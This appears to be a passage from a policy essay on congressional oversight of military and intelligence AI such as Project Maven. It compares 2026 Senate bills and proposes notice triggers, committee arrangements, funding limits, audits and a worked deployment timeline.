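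The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, began even earlier. It lists a classified evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had integrated Maven. The evaluation is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike. Because it is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the inspectors warned about outdated map data. If they did, nobody fixed the problem before the strike.

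### The case that the rules will not matter

Congress could also pass a rule as soon as the history predicts and still learn almost nothing from it. The historical delays measure when Congress passed a law, not when its members understood a programme, and with AI the gap between the two could be large. A committee might receive a report on a model that the agency had since replaced, from officials who could not explain the model and did not control the company that made it. Deeks quotes the staff of a federal commission on AI, who interviewed officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Such officials could answer every question honestly without helping the committee understand the model.

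Deeks argues that Congress may take little interest in oversight because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China. Congress saw the CIA in a similar way in the 1950s, when the competitor was the Soviet Union, and wrote no rules for covert action. The longer the armed forces rely on AI, the harder it will be to take it away. Congress had arranged, for example, for Section 702 surveillance to continue for a time even if the law authorizing it lapsed.

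A good test of this argument is whether Congress changes something an agency is already doing with AI, by denying the agency money or by objecting until it publicly stops. Passing a reporting law would not settle the argument. The ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would count only if the military was already using AI that way. There is about a 25 per cent chance of a public example by the end of 2028. This test would miss secret examples, but the public record of covert action gives little reason to expect many.

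## What design would give oversight of national-security AI the best chance?

A notice helps Congress only if it arrives while members can still change something, describes the system accurately, and reaches people who understand it. Many of the older rules fail to meet at least one of these conditions. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares six Senate bills from the first half of 2026 that would regulate military AI in different ways. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Ashley Deeks recommends starting with procedures, because legislators can usually agree on those more easily than on what AI should be allowed to do.

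### What should trigger a notice

Congress could require notice each time officials approve a use of an AI system, replace a model or drop a safeguard. Notification rules need a distinct event to report. Patel objects that AI systems that run continuously may not seem to offer one, but officials still make each of these decisions separately.

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposed a detailed procedure for overseeing new uses. Before an agency used a high-risk tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool, naming the agencies allowed to use it, and certifying that the use is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The president would notify the congressional committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. A tool would count as high-risk if it could well cause deaths,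 or if its exposure could seriously damage relations with other countries.

A president who had to approve every targeting tool would soon start signing the approvals without reading them. The intelligence committees faced a similar problem in 1978 and let one general finding cover routine covert actions. Deeks suggests cabinet-level signatures instead. A sensible rule would require the president's signature only for AI that could start a conflict by itself and let the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence sign for the rest.

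Approving a use once is not enough, because an agency can later install a far more capable model without changing the paperwork. Requiring new approval when a model crosses a capability threshold would catch some of these upgrades. For example, standard tests might show that the new model can carry out a cyber attack without help when the old one could not. The Pentagon's new steering committee on advanced AI already has to write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

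For commercial models, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the government publish which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency. Such a list will go out of date quickly, and a model that is harmless in one job can be dangerous in another. A threshold is therefore more useful as a signal to retest a system and tell the committees than as the only trigger for a review.

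Waived safeguards are easier to define, because someone has to authorise the waiver. The existing rule covers only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Congress could extend it to targeting software and to limits written into contracts, such as the two that Anthropic wanted. Officials could avoid needing a waiver by rewriting the safeguard, so the rule would have to cover permanent changes too.

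Incidents are harder because investigators may need months after a strike to learn whether software contributed to a mistake. Notice should therefore be due whenever AI helped choose the target of a strike that harmed civilians, even if nobody yet blames the AI. The Senate bills mostly concern technical failures, and Just Security found that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of failures that occur because people trust a system too much.

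Too many notices could bury the important ones, as seems to have happened with cyber operations before Congress added a risk test in 2019, so the scheme below separates serious incidents from minor ones. Its deadlines come from existing or proposed rules on related subjects, including special access programmes, strikes and cyber operations.

| Trigger | What the committees receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
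| New high-risk use | Purpose, test results, safeguards and the name of the responsible official | 30 days before use begins |
| Upgrade that crosses a capability threshold | New test results and any new functions | Within 14 days |
| Safeguard waived or removed | The reason, the duration and who approved it | Within 7 days |
| Serious incident | What happened and what the AI did | Within 48 hours |
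| Minor failures and near misses | Totals and recurring faults | Every quarter |

### Definitions that survive relabelling

The Pentagon once left cyber activities out of a report by reading the law narrowly. A rule for AI would be just as easy to avoid if it covered only "autonomous weapons". The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* from the Office of Senator Kelly uses the standard definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes software that only recommends targets.

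The *HALO Act* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff instead lists functions. It applies to AI that helps "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", but only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The listed functions would cover most of what Project Maven does, but an official could argue that Maven is neither kind of system. The House defence bill uses broader language in a section that orders the Pentagon to update its directive. It includes AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, whether or not anyone calls the system a weapon. This could still exclude a general chatbot that an officer consults about a target, because the chatbot wasn't meant for that purpose.

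The *SAM AI Bill* (2026) from the Office of Senator Gillibrand lists "intelligence support to lethal targeting," cyber operations, and surveillance inside the United States among its high-consequence uses. But it has the secretary of defense designate those uses, so a reluctant secretary might designate very few.

A stronger definition would depend on how people use an AI system's output. The rule would apply when an officer uses the output to choose a target, detain someone, search for an American or attack a network. This could cover tools as trivial as a spellchecker, so Congress could let agencies exempt such tools if an official signs a written reason that an auditor can read. Agencies might still exempt too much, but there would be a record of each exemption.

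Vague adjectives cause a related problem. Both the current directive and the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) from the Office of Senator Slotkin rely on "appropriate" human judgment. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that leaving the word undefined created a "loophole" that would probably make the bill meaningless. The Senate defence bill would be easier for an inspector to check because it lists what operators must be able to do, such as stopping the system, but it does not say how much time they must have. That time could be short, since the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of at least one every 87 seconds.

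### Timing, rivals and the president

In the 1970s Senator Daniel Inouye asked the CIA for notice before it took "irrevocable actions". Congress similarly gets 30 days' notice before a new special access programme begins, and it could require the same wait before AI is first used in lethal targeting. Routine upgrades would need prompt notice but no wait.

Many people in both parties would object that China will not wait. Senator Slotkin's own summary of her bill says the military must adopt AI "at speed and at scale". A month's delay also matters more for AI than for a bomber, because new models come out so often. An article in Just Security adds that AI projects rarely pass through neat stages, and that some failure is necessary in developing them. Overseers who insist on fixed schedules and outputs could push agencies to keep building the wrong thing.

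These are good reasons to keep the wait narrow. Agencies could experiment freely, and the 30 days could run during their final tests, so the wait would often add little time. In an emergency, the secretary of defense could start without waiting, tell the committees within 48 hours and seek renewal after 90 days. That exception would tempt officials in a long war. Senator Gillibrand's bill has a similar weakness, because it permits delayed notice of some high-consequence AI when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. Publishing the number of emergency starts each year would at least show whether the exception had become routine.

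Presidents could also argue that a waiting period interferes with their command of the armed forces. That argument would be strong against a rule that made a commander wait before a particular strike, but much weaker against one that made the Pentagon wait before first fielding a tool. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and the Pentagon already waits 30 days before starting a special access programme.

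However, Congress cannot keep a veto for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber could not overturn an executive decision on its own, because Congress must act by passing a law. A bill by Senators Coons and Reed may conflict with this ruling. It would exempt some weapons from legal and review requirements if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, a person supervised them continuously, and Congress received notice and did not object. If a committee's vote counted as an objection, a court might well refuse to enforce that objection. A waiting period avoids the problem because it only gives Congress time to pass a law or deny funds.

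### Who should know

Notices about targeting systems should go to the full defence and intelligence committees, since the defence committees oversee the strikes and the intelligence committees oversee much of the information behind them. Notices about domestic surveillance should also go to the judiciary committees. The Gang of Eight exception would remain only for covert action.

Every committee would also need staff who can understand the test results. The Just Security article on intelligence agencies recommends assigning committee aides to functions, such as AI, instead of to agencies. It also recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress expert advice on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A pool of perhaps a dozen cleared specialists could serve all the committees, and Congress would have to give them access to compartmented programmes.

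The fear of leaks is more justified here than it is for a list of past strikes. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. An enemy with current figures like these would know when to move its tanks. But the specialists could study a system's errors without learning the names of its targets, and they could work in a secure room with a log of who opened each file. The officers who use a system and the engineers who build it already know its faults, so a dozen more readers would add only slightly to the risk.

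Legislators' limited technical knowledge, which also worries Patel, is a more serious difficulty. But members do not need to understand how a model works to ask why the Pentagon wants a tool that misses more tanks than its analysts do. Senator Slotkin's bill would require a similar comparison. The secretary could waive the bill's ban on certain autonomous weapons only after the Pentagon showed that their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. Specialists would still have to judge whether the test was fair, since a system can do well on clear images of familiar ground and fail elsewhere.

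### Four proposals for existing committees

Congress could assign oversight of national-security AI to its existing committees, a new select committee, or a joint committee of both chambers. In 2021 Hathaway and colleagues made four proposals for improving the existing committees. They had drones, special operations and cyber operations in mind, but AI raises the same problem, because each committee sees only some of the facts.

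1. The armed services, intelligence and foreign relations committees would share more members. Each would include at least one member from each party from each of the other two. The chairs and ranking members would also sit on the other committees without a vote, because an ordinary member can do little to steer colleagues who lack the same information. Republicans would have to drop their rule against senators serving on both armed services and foreign relations.

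2. Committees would hold joint briefings on operations that concern several of them. After the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a former aide recalled, a joint briefing let members "trace the intelligence, to targeting, to the operation itself". Agencies would also have to settle their disagreements before appearing together.

3. Members could share classified information with colleagues and committee staff in defined circumstances. One possible test is whether a reasonable person would consider the disclosure necessary for making law. Senators already share some secrets informally, so a written rule might make the practice safer.

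4. Congress would create its own National Security Council, modelled on the president's. Committee leaders would meet regularly to tell each other about matters that overlap, and their staff would have a similar group. The council would have no power over bills, so no committee would lose any.

Joint briefings suit AI best because, after a mistaken strike, the intelligence agency that supplied an image, the unit that ran the software and the commander who approved the target could explain their roles to the same people. The congressional council would take more effort. One aide warned that such coordination is "a time sink and it's hard", and Hathaway and colleagues accept that the council would need more money for staff. Party leaders would also have to want it to work. Its great advantage is that it needs no help from the White House. The House adopts its rules every two years, next in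 January 2027, and could make some of these changes then.

### A select committee or a joint committee

A select committee on AI in each chamber could develop more expertise and follow a system from purchase to use. But Hathaway and colleagues opposed a federal commission's similar plan for cybersecurity because it would separate cybersecurity from the other subjects it affects. That objection is stronger for AI, which agencies now use for translation, spying and war planning. The politics are also discouraging, since almost every committee leader refused to give up jurisdiction when Senator John McCain proposed a select committee on cybersecurity in 2011.

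Deeks, writing in Just Security, prefers a joint committee on AI with a subcommittee for national security and a permanent staff. She imagines it partly as an "in-house think tank". The atomic energy committee had a larger role, since it could send bills to both chambers.

The Congressional Research Service has summarized the arguments for and against a joint committee on intelligence, and most of them apply to AI. Supporters expect less partisanship, deeper knowledge and fewer duplicate briefings. Opponents think a single committee would have less influence in each chamber, and they value having two committees that can reach different conclusions. Scope would also be a problem, because the atomic committee handled every bill that was mainly about atomic energy, a technology few people outside government used, while a committee with the same power over AI would compete with nearly every other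 committee in Congress.

The existing committees are therefore best placed to receive notices and handle legislation, provided that they share members and brief each other. A joint committee without power over bills could employ the technical specialists. It would take no authority from the existing committees, and specialists who stayed for years could remember what an agency had promised about an earlier model.

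### Money and expiry dates

The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president had made a finding. Congress could likewise forbid spending on a high-risk AI use until the committees had received the notice and test results. Agencies would then have a reason to send both on time, and the ban would be harder to ignore than a cut to an official's travel budget.

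Presidents and commanders would reply that Congress would never switch off a system that soldiers rely on in a war, and they would probably be right. A threat to withhold new money is more believable. An agency that broke the reporting rules could keep its current system but could not expand it or buy the next version. The Just Security article on intelligence agencies favours giving them more flexible funding for AI, with a yearly review. Funding would continue even if projects had failed, as long as the agency had followed Congress's directions. If it had not, the committees could stop the funding immediately.

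A sunset clause would force a wider review, perhaps every three years. When Section 702 lapsed, existing orders let collection continue for months, so the administration had little reason to bargain. An AI law could avoid this by allowing 90 days to wind down a use, which would prevent a sudden loss while keeping pressure on both sides to bargain.

Congress can make that threat only if people can still do the work without the system. A bill by Senators Kelly and Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of its personnel. Agencies could also hold regular exercises with the AI turned off. If these showed that analysts could no longer find targets without it, members would know that voting to end its use had become much more disruptive.

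### Tests, audits and whistleblowers

Agencies and suppliers both want their systems to pass, so somebody else should run the most important tests. Senator Schiff's bill has the most complete testing plan of the six. It would require tests to include realistic numbers of civilians in the test area and to examine how people and software work together, and it would apply no matter how the Pentagon bought the system. Congress could also require testers to send their results to the committees and the secretary at the same time, so that nobody could withhold a bad result.

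The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could check the results. Presidents can dismiss inspectors general but not the head of the GAO. But the GAO's access to intelligence agencies is limited. A 2010 law reaffirmed its authority to audit them, and the following year the director of national intelligence issued a directive that set a general policy of cooperation but excluded matters related to "intelligence capabilities and activities." Congress would have to override that exclusion in the case of AI.

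According to Patel, Deeks also suggests an expert board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A president could disable another such board by removing its members, so it should supplement the GAO. Patel herself suggests that Congress could make agencies' internal watchdogs answer directly to the committees. For surveillance, she suggests having the FISA court examine AI when it approves the rules for Section 702, which would work only if Congress revived that law.

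Auditors also need access to the companies. A Senate bill, S. 4656, covers contracts for "hosting" and "integration" as well as for building a model. This is useful because Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. Auditors who could inspect only a model's developer could miss changes that another company made.

Much of what auditors need to know will come from insiders, as when James Bamford telephoned the Church Committee. Senator Schiff's bill includes protection for personnel who work on military AI, according to The Debrief, and MeriTalk describes a June 2026 bill with confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse. Congress should extend such protection to company employees, since an engineer may see a fault before any officer does. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some employees may simply dislike military work, but cleared committee staff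 can check complaints privately. That is safer than leaving a frustrated employee with only a reporter to call.

### What the public could see

For decades, governments kept even the total intelligence budget secret. Since 2007 Congress has required the director of national intelligence to publish the total for the main intelligence programme, while the rest of the budget has mostly stayed classified. A yearly AI report could similarly count high-risk uses, waived safeguards, emergency starts, serious incidents, and civilians killed in strikes where AI helped choose the target. Patel proposes publishing unclassified summaries of agencies' AI inventories, and notes that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already disclose some of their uses of AI.

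Totals can mislead, as the official count of drone deaths did when outsiders could not match it to particular strikes. The GAO should check a sample of the records behind each figure. Congress should also put the duty in a statute, which a president cannot revoke.

### A deployment from approval to incident

Suppose a military command wants to add an AI agent to its targeting system. The agent searches satellite images and intelligence reports for militant leaders, then ranks the places where each might be. An officer approves or rejects each suggestion, and a second analyst checks it. The command operates where the United States is not openly at war, so the 48-hour notice for sensitive strikes applies. The command begins using the agent on day 31.

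| Day | Event | Who learns under current rules | Who learns under the proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Pentagon approves the agent | No committee, unless the agent belongs to a new special access programme | Defence and intelligence committees, 30 days before use |
| 120 | The supplier installs a much more capable model | No committee | Both sets of committees, by day 134 |
| 200 | The command drops the second analyst's check to save time | No committee, because the agent falls outside the autonomous weapons directive | Both sets of committees, by day 207 |
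| 230 | An officer notices that the agent has ranked a clinic as a hideout | The unit | The unit at once, and the committees in the quarterly report on day 270 |
| 260 | A strike based on an old map kills nine civilians | Defence committees, by day 262, in a notice that need not mention the agent | Both sets of committees, by day 262, with the agent's role |
| 290 | The military is still investigating | Committees wait for the findings or read about them in the press | Committees hold a joint briefing with the agent's records |

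The proposed rules would give Congress two good chances to prevent the strike. On day 1, a technical aide reading the test results could ask how the agent handles outdated maps. On day 207, members would learn that no human was checking for such mistakes anymore, and could demand that the command restore the check or stop using the agent.

Members would learn of the near miss on day 230 too late, because the quarterly report would arrive ten days after the strike. Congress could require notice within a week of any near miss that might have killed civilians. A large campaign could produce hundreds of notices, so it might be better to send them to the technical staff, who could alert members to a pattern.

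Within two days of the strike, members would know that an AI agent had suggested the target and that the command had removed a safeguard. They could order the Pentagon to preserve the records and block money for expanding the system until they received an explanation. Under current rules, they might not know that an agent was involved.

Officials could avoid most of this oversight on day 1 by deciding that the agent was only a search tool. But they would have to sign a written reason for the exemption, and after the strike an auditor could compare that reason with the agent's list of targets.
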